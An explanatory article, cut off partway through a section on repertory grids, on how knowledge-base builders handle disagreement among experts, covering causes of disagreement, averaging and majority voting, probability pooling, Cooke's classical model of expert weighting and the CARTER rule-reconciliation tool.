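# Handling disagreement among experts when building knowledge bases

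## What a knowledge base needs from experts, and the ways experts disagree

A knowledge base is a store of facts, rules, probabilities or labelled examples from which a computer system or its users draw conclusions. Much of the material comes from human experts, often because nobody has written it down or no data exist to replace it. Builders who consult more than one expert soon find that two of them contradict each other. If one physician thinks a finding points to pneumonia and a colleague thinks it does not, the builder still has to store something, such as an average, the majority's answer, a corrected version that both physicians accept, or both answers. The builders of expert systems argued over this choice in the 1980s, and risk analysts, forecasters and the companies that train language models face it too.

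### Rules, probabilities and labels

Expert systems were programs meant to give specialist advice, and they typically stored their knowledge as if-then rules. A well-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford University program of the 1970s that advised physicians on which antibiotics to give for an infection. Two of its creators, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, describe its design in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of their 1984 book on the system. MYCIN's two main parts were a knowledge base of medical facts and associations and a separate inference engine that applied them to the patient. The engine mostly worked backwards. It started with the question to be answered, such as the identity of the organism, looked up the rules that could answer it, and checked whether their conditions held.

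Under one MYCIN rule, a bacterium is a *Bacteroides* with certainty 0.9 if it is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a staining result) and anaerobic (able to live without oxygen), came from the patient's blood, and probably entered through the gut. The person entering the rule typed 9 when the program prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10. The 0.9 is therefore that person's judgment, not a measured frequency, and a second specialist might well have typed 6.

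A Bayesian network stores probabilities in place of rules. It is a diagram in which arrows join variables. Each variable usually has a table of probabilities, with one row for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. If pneumonia and asthma both point to cough, and each is either present or absent, the table for cough needs four rows. Ten such causes would need 1,024. Without data, an expert has to supply the numbers, but first somebody has to decide which arrows to draw. Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (*Causal knowledge engineering*, 2024) built a set of these networks for COVID-19 between March and July 2020, when almost nobody had good data on the disease. They relied mainly on experts for the arrows, and treated any numbers as illustrations of how a network should behave.

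The developers of language models collect expertise, or at least human judgment, in another form. An annotator is a person who labels data used to train or test a model. A preference label is an annotator's record of which of two model responses is better. A reward model is a model that developers train on preference labels to score responses, and they then use its scores to train a language model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that this procedure rests on assumptions that developers seldom check: that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the truth when annotators disagree. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name of the procedure.)

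Calling a file of preference labels a knowledge base uses the term a little loosely. Mascaro and colleagues reserve it for structured information that specifies how the pieces relate, so that inference is possible, and the labels have no such structure until a reward model learns from them. The wider usage is still sensible, because whoever compiles the labels must decide how to handle conflicting answers, just as the builder of a rule base must.

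### What a knowledge engineer does

A knowledge engineer puts an expert's knowledge into a form that a program can use. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum called this work the art of applying the tools of AI research to hard problems "requiring experts' knowledge for their solution". A large part of it is elicitation, a planned procedure for getting knowledge or judgments from an expert in a usable form. Elicitation can use interviews, workshops, questionnaires, or a labelling screen that shows two responses with a button under each.

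Buchanan and Shortliffe describe the routine for MYCIN in another chapter, *Knowledge Engineering*. The expert told the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes, reran old cases to check that nothing had broken, and took any problems back to the expert. The expert then tried new cases until one went wrong, and they repeated the process. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases had passed without trouble. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought the loop was simple and effective but very slow, and admitted they had underestimated the intellectual effort.

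Because the loop has a single expert, the engineer knows whom to ask when a case goes wrong, and the expert's answer is final. Neither is true once there is a second expert.

### Why builders consult several experts anyway

The simplest reason to consult several experts is that no one person knows enough. Mascaro and colleagues found nobody with authoritative knowledge of all the aspects of COVID-19 that they needed, and they recommend at least three experts for each network, from different fields and backgrounds. Mittal and Dym (1985), in *Knowledge Acquisition from Multiple Experts*, observed that builders who rely on one specialist have trouble judging whether they have chosen a suitable task. Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, notes that groups often make better probability judgments than individuals.

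Disagreement among experts is to be expected when building expert systems. Shaw and Gaines observe in *Comparing Conceptual Structures* that developers turned to these systems precisely in domains that did not yet have a body of agreed, objective knowledge.

Software can detect some of the clashes. EMYCIN, a tool for building systems modeled on MYCIN, compared each new rule with the existing rules about the same quantity and reported a contradiction whenever two rules had the same conditions but conflicting conclusions. It left the expert to resolve the contradiction, which is little help when the two rules come from different experts. According to *Consensus Knowledge Acquisition* (Trice and Davis, 1989), developers at the time used rather crude workarounds. Some avoided projects with several experts altogether. Others appointed one expert as "knowledge czar" with the last word in any dispute,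 or told the experts to reach agreement without help.

The other obvious option is aggregation, which combines several experts' answers into one by a rule such as averaging or majority vote. It is quick and doesn't require the experts to resolve their disagreement, but whether it is right depends a good deal on why they disagreed.

### Six causes of disagreement

Hartley, drawing on work by Jeryl Mumpower and Thomas Stewart, reports that people commonly blame expert disagreement on incompetence, venality or ideology. Mumpower and Stewart thought these explanations left out a lot, because competent and honest experts also differ when they understand the problem differently, have different information, or organise the same information differently. Their work, combined with what Trice and Davis learned from rule bases and what Ghafouri and colleagues learned from annotators, gives six causes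 a builder is likely to meet.

1. Different words for one thing, or one word for two. One wine expert writes rules about a wine's "body" and another about its "robustness", while two annotators choosing the more "helpful" reply may take the word to mean informative and emotionally supportive respectively.
2. An unstated condition. One expert's rule pairs turkey with white wine and another's pairs it with rosé, because the first had no sauce in mind and the second a sweet one.
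3. Different evidence. In April 2020 one clinician had read a new report on COVID-19 complications that a colleague had not yet seen.
4. Different models of how the domain works. From the same records of people exposed to high doses of radiation, one scientist infers that the risk shrinks steadily towards zero as the dose falls, and another that below some dose there is no risk.
5. Different values or tastes. Two annotators agree about everything a reply contains, and one likes its bluntness while the other would have preferred something gentler.
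6. Error, or the lack of any settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

This list leaves out conflicts of interest because they are mostly a matter of whom to recruit and what to make them disclose. Hartley gives the example of an expert who owns a stock and may talk up its prospects. Trice and Davis also set conflicts of interest aside and assumed that their experts differed only over facts and judgments.

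A disagreement can also have more than one cause. Two specialists may hold different theories partly because they trained on different patients, and an annotator with no settled view may still lean towards whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues admit that sorting responses by cause requires judging which cause predominates.

### One split, several remedies

Suppose ten people answer a question and divide six to four.

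A builder who sees only that ten experts split six to four cannot tell why they disagree, or whether the majority's answer is the right one to record. Radiologists deciding whether a faint line on a scan is a fracture may split because each of them occasionally misreads such lines. The majority is then a good bet, as long as each radiologist is right more often than not and they do not all make the same mistakes. Wine experts may split between white and rosé for turkey because four of them assumed a sweet sauce, in which case the majority's answer is wrong for every diner who has the sauce. Annotators choosing between a blunt reply and a gentle one may differ only in taste, and a majority label then discards the preference of four people in ten.

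Averages have the same weakness. Suppose one physician, thinking of smokers, puts the chance of a complication at 0.8, and another, thinking of non-smokers, puts it at 0.2. If both are right about the patients they had in mind, and a share *s* of all patients smoke, the overall rate is 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*). The average of the two answers, 0.5, matches that rate only when half the patients smoke, and it is always too low for smokers and too high for non-smokers.

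The remedy therefore depends on the cause of the disagreement. When two experts use different words for the same thing, agreeing on a common term ends the dispute. Using one word for two different things is a worse problem because it can also produce false agreement, as when two annotators pick the same "helpful" reply for unrelated reasons. Repeating the question does not expose this. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass any test of consistency, so somebody has to investigate how annotators understand the instructions and then rewrite the instructions.

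When experts disagree because their rules leave out a condition, the solution is to write the condition down. The wine experts add the sauce to both rules and keep both, since neither rule was false. When experts disagree because they have seen different evidence, the natural step is to share each expert's evidence with the others and ask again.

Circulating evidence helps much less when experts already have the same evidence but interpret it through different theories. A builder can look for an observation that the theories predict differently, though for low doses of radiation that may take decades. Until then, the builder can reasonably keep both theories. Mascaro and colleagues explicitly allow a knowledge base to contain models that contradict each other.

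Observations cannot settle a difference in values. For such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend pluralistic methods, which represent several sets of preferences without merging them. Someone then has to make the non-technical decision of whose preferences should govern which answers.

Averaging and voting work best when experts disagree because of error, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Trice and Davis say that averaging makes no sense unless the experts' errors are random. If an annotator has no view at all, Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude the response or give it less weight.

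Looking for the cause of a disagreement costs money, so it is not always practical. A project can afford an afternoon with two specialists who disagree about one important rule, but a company with hundreds of thousands of preference labels cannot interview the annotators behind each disagreement. The experts may also have left the project, or they may not know why they believe what they believe.

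### The four positions

Four answers to the problem have serious defenders.

- Combine the experts' answers by a formula, perhaps with more weight for those who have a better record, and leave their reasons alone.
- Find the cause of the disagreement and repair it before combining anything.
- Hold a structured discussion under a facilitator, a person who runs the discussion without arguing for any of the positions in it.
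- Record the disagreement as it stands, with each view under its holder's name or with the spread of opinion intact.

Practitioners do mix these approaches. Trice and Davis strongly favor looking for the cause of a disagreement, because differing conclusions may be only symptoms of differing knowledge. Yet they accept that a formula may be useful when the experts have discussed their reasons and still disagree, or when the experts' knowledge bases are available but the experts are not. Shaw and Gaines want differences brought out and discussed, but they warn against forcing "a false consensus" on the group and would let a system's users draw on experts who still differ.

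The positions differ on a few questions, most of which evidence can at least partly answer. One is whether it is enough to combine experts' conclusions with a formula, without knowing their reasons. Those who favour discussion have to show that it makes experts more accurate, since a group can also converge because its members are tired or defer to the most senior person. Those who look for the causes of disagreement hope that experts will agree once they discover why they disagree, but the experts may still disagree. Recording every view postpones a choice that someone must still make when the system has to give a patient one recommendation, or when a developer has to decide what a reward model should learn from annotators who want different things.

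## The case for combining experts' answers by a formula

The basic argument for averaging is that the squared error of an average is never larger than the experts' mean squared error, whatever reasons they had for their answers. Averaging works best when the experts' errors fall on both sides of the truth. A separate theorem supports majority voting. In practice, a formula is also quick and cheap to apply, anyone can check it, and it can give more weight to experts with better records if someone is willing to measure them.

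### What averaging does to errors

Suppose several experts guess a number. The squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus the variance of their guesses. For guesses *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with mean *m*, and a true value *t*:

(*m* − *t*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *t*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

This holds because each expert's error is the sum of two parts, the difference between the guess and the mean guess and the difference between the mean guess and the truth. Squaring the error gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross terms cancel when summed over the experts, because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

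If the true value is 50 and two experts guess 40 and 70, their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The mean guess is 55, and each guess is 15 away from it, so the variance is 225. The squared error of the mean guess is therefore 250 − 225 = 25, which means it is off by 5 and closer to the true value than either expert's guess.

If the guesses are instead 60 and 70, the individual errors are still 10 and 20, and the average squared error is still 250. But the variance is only 25, so the squared error of the average is 250 − 25 = 225. The average is off by 15, and the builder would have done better to trust the expert who said 60. Both experts guessed too high, and averaging cannot remove an error they share.

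Adding experts doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If every expert has the same bias *b*, plus an independent random error with variance *σ*², the expected squared error of their average is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. If *b* and *σ* are both 10, the expected squared error is 200 with one expert, 120 with five and 101 with a hundred. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few experts. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that five to twelve experts are enough for a fairly robust simple average. They also advise recruiting people with varied knowledge and experience, which can reduce *b*.

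The formula *σ*²/*n* also assumes that very large errors are rare, which may not be true. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in a large set of experts' single-number forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors occur much more often than they would under a bell curve. Averages of such forecasts may never stabilize, however many experts contribute.

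### Majority votes and Condorcet's jury theorem

Labels such as "fracture" and "no fracture" have no average, so builders usually take a majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet published the main result about such votes in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes competence, which means that each voter has the same probability *p* of being right and that *p* is above one half. It also assumes independence, which means that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

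*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. This probability rises towards 1 as *n* grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Majority voting reduces accuracy when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If eleven voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

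Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Suppose one scan in ten contains a flaw that looks like a fracture to every radiologist. A majority vote will get those scans wrong whether the panel has three radiologists or three hundred, and the larger panel will make the mistake look better supported. The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, so it does not cover annotators who differ only in taste.

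### Two ways to pool probabilities

When experts give probabilities, the simplest formula is the linear pool, a weighted average of them:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The error identity also applies to probabilities if an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, so their simple average has the same guarantee as a simple average of guesses.

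The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead, raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For an event that either happens or doesn't, this gives

*p* = Π*pᵢ*^*wᵢ* / (Π*pᵢ*^*wᵢ* + Π(1 − *pᵢ*)^*wᵢ*)

If one expert gives a probability of 0.5 and another gives 0.99, with equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.745 and the logarithmic pool 0.91. The logarithmic pool moves further towards a confident expert, and if an expert with any weight says 0, the pooled probability is 0. Its advantage is that updating each expert's probabilities on new evidence and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating, provided the experts agree on what the evidence implies. The linear pool lacks this property, but it rules out a possibility only if every expert does, which makes it safer for a group that may include an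 overconfident expert.

To estimate an uncertain quantity, such as next year's number of infections, a builder needs a full distribution from each expert, not just one probability. Averaging the experts' ranges is a mistake, because the result can be a range that none of them believes. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which lies outside both ranges. A linear pool of the two distributions keeps both views and spreads the probability between 0 and 11.

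How experts' answers are combined matters even to someone who wants only a single best guess. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, averaged medians had errors typically 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted pools of distributions. Cooke and colleagues call this a 46% improvement, but a ratio of 1.46 means that pooling removed a bit under a third of the error. That is still a large gain, and it requires asking each expert for only three numbers instead of one.

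### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method he called the classical model, which sets the weights by testing the experts.

The analyst first writes seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives a good example. The analyst wants to know what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. In November 2019, experts estimate the share for recent years, shortly before the World Health Organization publishes the figures.

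For every question, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

The calibration score then measures how well those probabilities match what happened. (Calibration is the match between an expert's stated probabilities and how often the events occur.) The analyst counts the share *sₖ* of true answers that fell in each interval, compares it with the stated probability *pₖ*, and calculates

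2*N* Σ *sₖ* ln(*sₖ*/*pₖ*)

where *N* is the number of seed questions. A perfect match gives zero. For a well-calibrated expert this quantity roughly follows a known curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that such an expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. A score near 1 is excellent, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

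An expert could earn a good calibration score with uselessly wide ranges. The information score guards against this by rewarding concentrated distributions. The analyst chooses a background distribution for each question, usually an even spread over a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers. If *rₖ* is the background's probability for an interval, the score for one question is Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*rₖ*), and the analyst averages this over the questions. Halving the width of an expert's ranges roughly doubles the score.

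The weight is the product of the two scores. For example, three experts might answer ten seed questions about percentages, all giving 50 as their median every time but differing in how sure they are.

| Expert's 90% range | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 79% |
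| 40 to 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 20% |
| 45 to 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | Under 1% |

The third expert gave the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because six of the ten answers fell outside them. This result is typical because calibration scores within a panel vary by factors of thousands, while information scores usually vary by less than a factor of three, so narrow ranges cannot make up for bad calibration.

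The last element is a cut-off. Any expert whose calibration score falls below it gets a weight of zero. It is there so that experts can get the best expected score in the long run only by stating their true beliefs. The theory doesn't fix its value. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) describes three options. The analyst can use a conventional threshold such as 0.05, set it so low that everyone counts, or choose whichever value gives the pooled distribution the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. The third option typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight, so the method often ends up choosing a single expert instead of combining several. Cooke's defence is that the remaining experts already cover the others' input, and that the excluded experts' answers still help to fix the range of possible values.

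The analyst finally applies the weights to the questions of interest in a linear pool.

The calibration score can penalize an expert for getting medians exactly right. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions. The one who also got four medians exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the scoring puts a true answer that equals the median in the lower interval. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences, and against relying on the eight to ten seed questions that Cooke originally suggested. They would use at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more.

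### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Experts differ in how well they do on these tests. Cooke's *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that in 49 professional studies, on subjects from volcanoes to child health insurance, only 140 of 530 experts had calibration scores of at least 0.05. The best and worst scores in a study generally differed by a factor of ten thousand or more.

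Performance weights nearly always score better than equal weights when the same seed questions are used to set the weights and test the result. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found this in 32 of 33 studies. In Cooke's later collection of 58 studies, performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information in 53 and better calibration in 45. Hanea and Nane compared calibration in 63 studies, many of them older, and counted small differences as ties. Performance weights were clearly better calibrated in 51% of the studies and equal weights in 8%, and the remaining 41% were ties.

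That is weak evidence, since weights chosen to suit a set of questions should do well on those questions. The ideal test would use the true answers to the questions of interest, but these seldom become available. Researchers therefore split the seed questions, set the weights on one part and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke chose to use 80% of the questions to set the weights. With ten seed questions, that leaves two for the test, and they averaged the results over all 45 possible pairs.

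On this test, performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about twice in ten million tries.

Performance weights had the better combined score because their distributions were much narrower, though equal weights were slightly better calibrated. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score outside the sample was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Neither figure is bad, since a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. In the earlier 33 studies, performance weights were about twice as informative once at least half the questions were used to set the weights. Which method is better depends on the user. An engineer who can't act on a range of 10 to 1,000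 may accept slightly worse calibration for a narrower range, but someone who mainly worries about missing an extreme value has less reason to switch to performance weights.

The advantage also depends heavily on having one very good expert. When the best expert got all the weight, the combined score was typically twice that of equal weights, compared with 1.4 times in other cases.

Statisticians have argued over these comparisons since Robert Clemen first asked how well the weights perform on new questions. Colson and Cooke recount the dispute, though Cooke is a party to it because he invented the method. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same procedure to more studies and found a significant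 advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 but not in a set of 40.

Cooke objects that testing by removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and his example is persuasive. One expert says a coin has a 0.8 chance of heads and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the pool gives heads a probability of 0.5. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool's probability of heads rises to 0.68. The pool therefore gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head has the same effect in the other direction. Over ten tosses, the penalty multiplies to a factor of about 100.

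The coin example doesn't explain every poor result for performance weights. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, they did worse than equal weights however the researchers divided the questions. Small sets of seed questions can also make the weights unstable. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and there were 560 ways to choose the 13 questions that set the weights. Seven experts had all the weight under some choices and none under others. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the general method rather than any particular set of weights.

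They also ran a test that didn't require splitting the questions. If differences between experts are only noise, shuffling the answers among a panel's members should not change the pattern of the panel's scores. They shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. By chance, two or three of the original panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that the experts might be effectively interchangeable in only about a fifth of the panels.

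This is good evidence that some experts are reliably better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least across the seed questions of one study. Cooke and colleagues also argue that if the differences are real, equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow, because an equal average can beat the better of two unequal experts, as it did with the guesses of 40 and 70, and weights estimated from ten questions contain a good deal of error. Shuffling also cannot show that skill on the seed questions carries over to the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

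Hanea and colleagues think performance weights are usually better, but they consider it an open question whether the improvement is worth the effort. The evidence seems to justify performance weighting for a few important quantities when good seed questions exist. Otherwise, weighting experts equally is a respectable default.

### Speed, cost and persuasive speakers

An equally weighted pool needs only the experts' answers. A panel is unlikely to discuss every row of a Bayesian network's 1,024-row table. Three experts can fill in the rows separately, or fill in a smaller set from which software calculates the rest, and the builder can average their answers the same afternoon. If a fourth expert joins later, the builder can recalculate in seconds, whereas a panel would have to meet again.

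The classical model takes more work. Somebody has to find seed questions, which Cooke and colleagues say takes deep knowledge of the subject. They consider it an even greater obstacle that few analysts can run the method and explain it to a client. But much of the work is writing questions with a clear meaning, which any project should do anyway.

Another limitation for people who build knowledge bases is that the classical model is designed for continuous quantities, such as a number of infections or a rise in sea level. Hanea and Nane note that practitioners have rarely used it for the probabilities of separate events, and that reliable scores would require many more seed questions for such events. A builder can sometimes turn a probability into a quantity, for example by asking experts for percentiles of the share of pneumonia patients who have a cough. A label on a single scan cannot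 be converted this way, but a project can still check each labeller against cases with known answers.

Formulas are also easy to inspect. A builder can store each expert's answer with the weights, so a reader who doubts the result can recalculate it or see how it changes without a particular expert. In the classical model, the experts and the analyst commit to the procedure before anyone sees the outcome, so an expert who receives no weight can't complain that someone changed the rules afterwards.

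Finally, a formula gives no advantage to the person who argues best. Experts who answer privately can't defer to the most senior member of the group or give way to the most stubborn. Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor colleagues' recommendations predict how well people judge uncertain facts, so deferring to status is unlikely to improve accuracy. They advise against weighting experts by reputation, citations or self-assessment, and would give unequal weights only to experts who have been tested on similar questions. Even the established methods built around discussion include part of this safeguard, because they collect every expert's private answer before anyone starts to talk.

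## The case for finding the cause of a disagreement before combining anything

A formula for combining experts' answers doesn't take their reasons into account. Trice and Davis think differing answers may result from differing knowledge, and they call it "premature" to combine the answers before trying to reconcile that knowledge.

Trice and Davis argue that because an expert system chains its rules together, one faulty rule can spoil the advice in many cases. A builder who pools the final recommendations has to deal with each of those cases, while correcting the rule may fix all of them. They also worry that experts who never discussed the reasoning behind a combined result are likely to dislike it or refuse responsibility for it. Cooke's classical model is likely to provoke that reaction because it often gives most of a panel no weight.

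Trice and Davis are also wary of debate. Software of the 1980s could help people set out the arguments for and against a claim, but it didn't suggest how to resolve the difference. They think it unwise for people to argue until somebody has established that the experts really disagree.

Prospector, an expert system for mineral exploration, attached numerical strengths to its rules. When two rules had the same conditions and conclusion but different strengths, the program reported an inconsistency, and the knowledge engineer had to resolve it by talking to the experts. O'Leary's *Identifying Conflicting Probabilistic Knowledge in Multiple Knowledge Base Systems* quotes this description, by Prospector's René Reboh, with approval. O'Leary, who had found conflicting probabilities in the medical system Pathfinder, also gives a reason not to average such numbers. If one expert puts an event's probability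 at 1 and another at 0, an average hides a useful warning that either one expert has made a mistake or the two have different models of the world.

In *Extracting Useful Advice from Conflicting Expertise*, Reboh (1983) proposed a method for automatically locating where several experts disagree and the sources of their disagreement, to help a user decide whose opinion to take. Trice and Davis instead wanted the experts to resolve the disagreement before any user saw it.

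### How CARTER compares two rule bases

Trice and Davis built a prototype called CARTER (Conflict Analyzer for Targeted Expert Resolution). The idea came from software debugging tools that list common bugs with their likely causes and fixes. CARTER had a catalogue of ten kinds of discrepancy between rule bases, each with a way of detecting it and one or more ways of resolving it.

Two experts use CARTER after each has built a rule base alone. The program finds a discrepancy, proposes a diagnosis and suggests a repair. The experts discuss it, then accept the suggestion, change their rules another way, or leave them as they are. Whatever they agree on goes into a third rule base, and the comparison starts again. The process ends when the two original rule bases match or the experts can find nothing more to agree on.

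The program makes its comparisons in a fixed order:

1. The goal, meaning the thing each rule base is supposed to recommend. In the worked example, the rules of a wine expert called Kevin end with a wine region, and those of his colleague Mary end with the name of a wine.
2. The vocabulary. Kevin's rules refer to "wine color" and Mary's to "wine recommended color".
3. The pattern of inference. One expert may choose a wine from the character of the meal (spicy or bland) and another from the type of main dish.
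4. The individual rules, which may draw different conclusions from the same condition.

There are two reasons to start with the goal. Rule bases on the same subject probably have the same goal, so the program can use it as a starting point for matching everything else. Experts also can't usefully discuss the details of their rules if the rules lead to different kinds of answer.

CARTER uses circumstantial evidence to judge whether two terms mean the same thing. It checks whether their names match, whether their possible values match, and whether they occupy similar places in the chain of rules. Kevin's "wine region" and Mary's "wine name" did not match on any of these. CARTER then looked one step back in Kevin's rules and found "wine grape", which shared eight values with Mary's "wine name". Both experts also inferred these terms from color, sweetness and body. CARTER identified the two terms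 as one concept and found that Kevin's rules took an extra step from grape to region. Mary could have written rules for that step, but they chose to drop it from Kevin's rules and renamed the shared concept "wine type".

Circumstantial evidence can mislead. CARTER suggested that Kevin's Pinot Gris and Mary's Soave might be two names for one wine, because both experts reached them from "white" and "dry". The experts correctly said they were different wines, so they only had to answer one question to fix the wrong guess. A program that merged terms without asking the experts would have stored the mistake.

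### The turkey rules, step by step

Kevin's rule base contains the rule "if the entrée is turkey, the wine is white", while Mary's contains "if the entrée is turkey, the wine is rosé". A vote between them would be a tie, and wine colors can't be averaged.

CARTER has three possible explanations for such a pair. The first is that "white" and "rosé" are two words for the same thing. The program rejects this because the experts have already agreed on their vocabulary, and making that possible is the benefit of leaving the rules until last. The second is that turkey goes with either wine and each expert forgot one of the two rules. CARTER asks the experts whether they want to keep both rules unchanged, and they say no.

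The remaining explanation is that both rules are too general, because each expert had some further condition in mind and didn't write it down. CARTER asks whether anything else affects the color of the wine. The experts answer that the sauce does. It then asks each of them which sauce they were thinking of. Kevin had assumed none, and Mary had assumed a sweet one. The program displays the rules with the condition added:

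- If the entrée is turkey and there is no sauce, the wine is white.
- If the entrée is turkey and the sauce is sweet, the wine is rosé.

Both experts accept both rules. No dinner can meet both sets of conditions, so the rules no longer contradict each other, and the merged rule base now contains something neither expert had recorded.

CARTER had no knowledge of food. It flagged that something might be missing, and the experts supplied the rest. The repair also creates more work for the experts, who have to list the other possible sauces and add them to the other rules that lead from the entrée to the color of the wine. These changes may expose further discrepancies. Until the experts make them, the system has no advice for somebody serving turkey with gravy, whereas the old rules would at least have given an answer.

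A more serious worry is that the method depends on experts being able to say what they assumed. Kevin may never have thought about sauce until the program asked him. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that experts find much of what they know hard to put into words, but that a language model can infer it from their decisions. A builder can make a rough check of this kind without a model by giving Kevin and Mary the same dozen dinners with different sauces and comparing their choices with the rules they say they follow.

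### Four kinds of repair

Trice and Davis found that the resolutions in their catalogue came down to four kinds.

- Negation: one expert persuades the other that a judgment is wrong, and the other changes it.
- Incorporation: one expert adds something that the other's rule base already has, or the other removes it. Kevin's deletion of "wine region" is an example.
- Compromise: both experts change something, as when they gave up "wine grape" and "wine name" for "wine type".
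- Elaboration: both experts add something, as they did with the sauce.

Compromise can also mean settling on an intermediate position, which is close to averaging, although the experts have heard each other's reasons by then. The transcripts include examples of every repair except negation, in which someone has to admit a mistake, so they make the process look more comfortable than it would often be.

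### Same word, different distinction

CARTER needs two finished rule bases, but Shaw and Gaines start before anyone has written a rule, with the concepts experts use to divide up their field. For any two concepts, they ask whether the experts use the same term and whether they draw the same distinction, which gives four possible relations.

| | Same distinction | Different distinctions |
|---|---|---|
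| Same term | Consensus | Conflict |
| Different terms | Correspondence | Contrast |

"Conflict" here has a narrower meaning than usual: experts use the same word for different things. In a case of contrast, experts may struggle to understand each other, but they will probably know whether they do. Shaw and Gaines give the example of two mathematicians who prove the same theorem, one by algebra and the other by geometry, using methods that have nothing in common except the result.

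To find out which relation holds, they use a repertory grid, a technique the psychologist George Kelly published in 1955. Kelly asked people to compare and contrast the significant people in their lives, which revealed distinctions that direct questions might not (Gaines and Shaw, 1993, *Knowledge acquisition tools based on personal construct psychology*). The technique suits experts because they often find it easier to compare examples than to define the concepts of their field. Each column of the grid is an example, and each row is an attribute with two opposite ends, such as "local" and "global". The expert rates every example on a scale between those ends.

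With several experts the procedure has three phases:

1. The experts agree on a list of examples.
2. Each expert, working alone, thinks of attributes and rates the examples on them. Software then looks for attributes from different experts that sort the examples in nearly the same way, whatever the experts called them. Such pairs are correspondences, and an attribute with no partner is a contrast.
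3. The experts exchange grids. Each receives the other's attributes with the ratings removed, and fills them in. If the new ratings resemble the originals, the two experts have consensus on that attribute. If they don't, there is a conflict.

### What the geographers meant by "model"

Shaw and Gaines tried the method on a small group of geographers who specialized in mapping techniques for geological exploration. In one exchange, expert B rated 11 techniques on 12 attributes that expert A had chosen, using a scale from 1 to 5. The software scored each attribute by how closely the two sets of ratings matched. The published ratings fit a simple formula:

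match = 100 × (1 − total difference ÷ largest possible difference)

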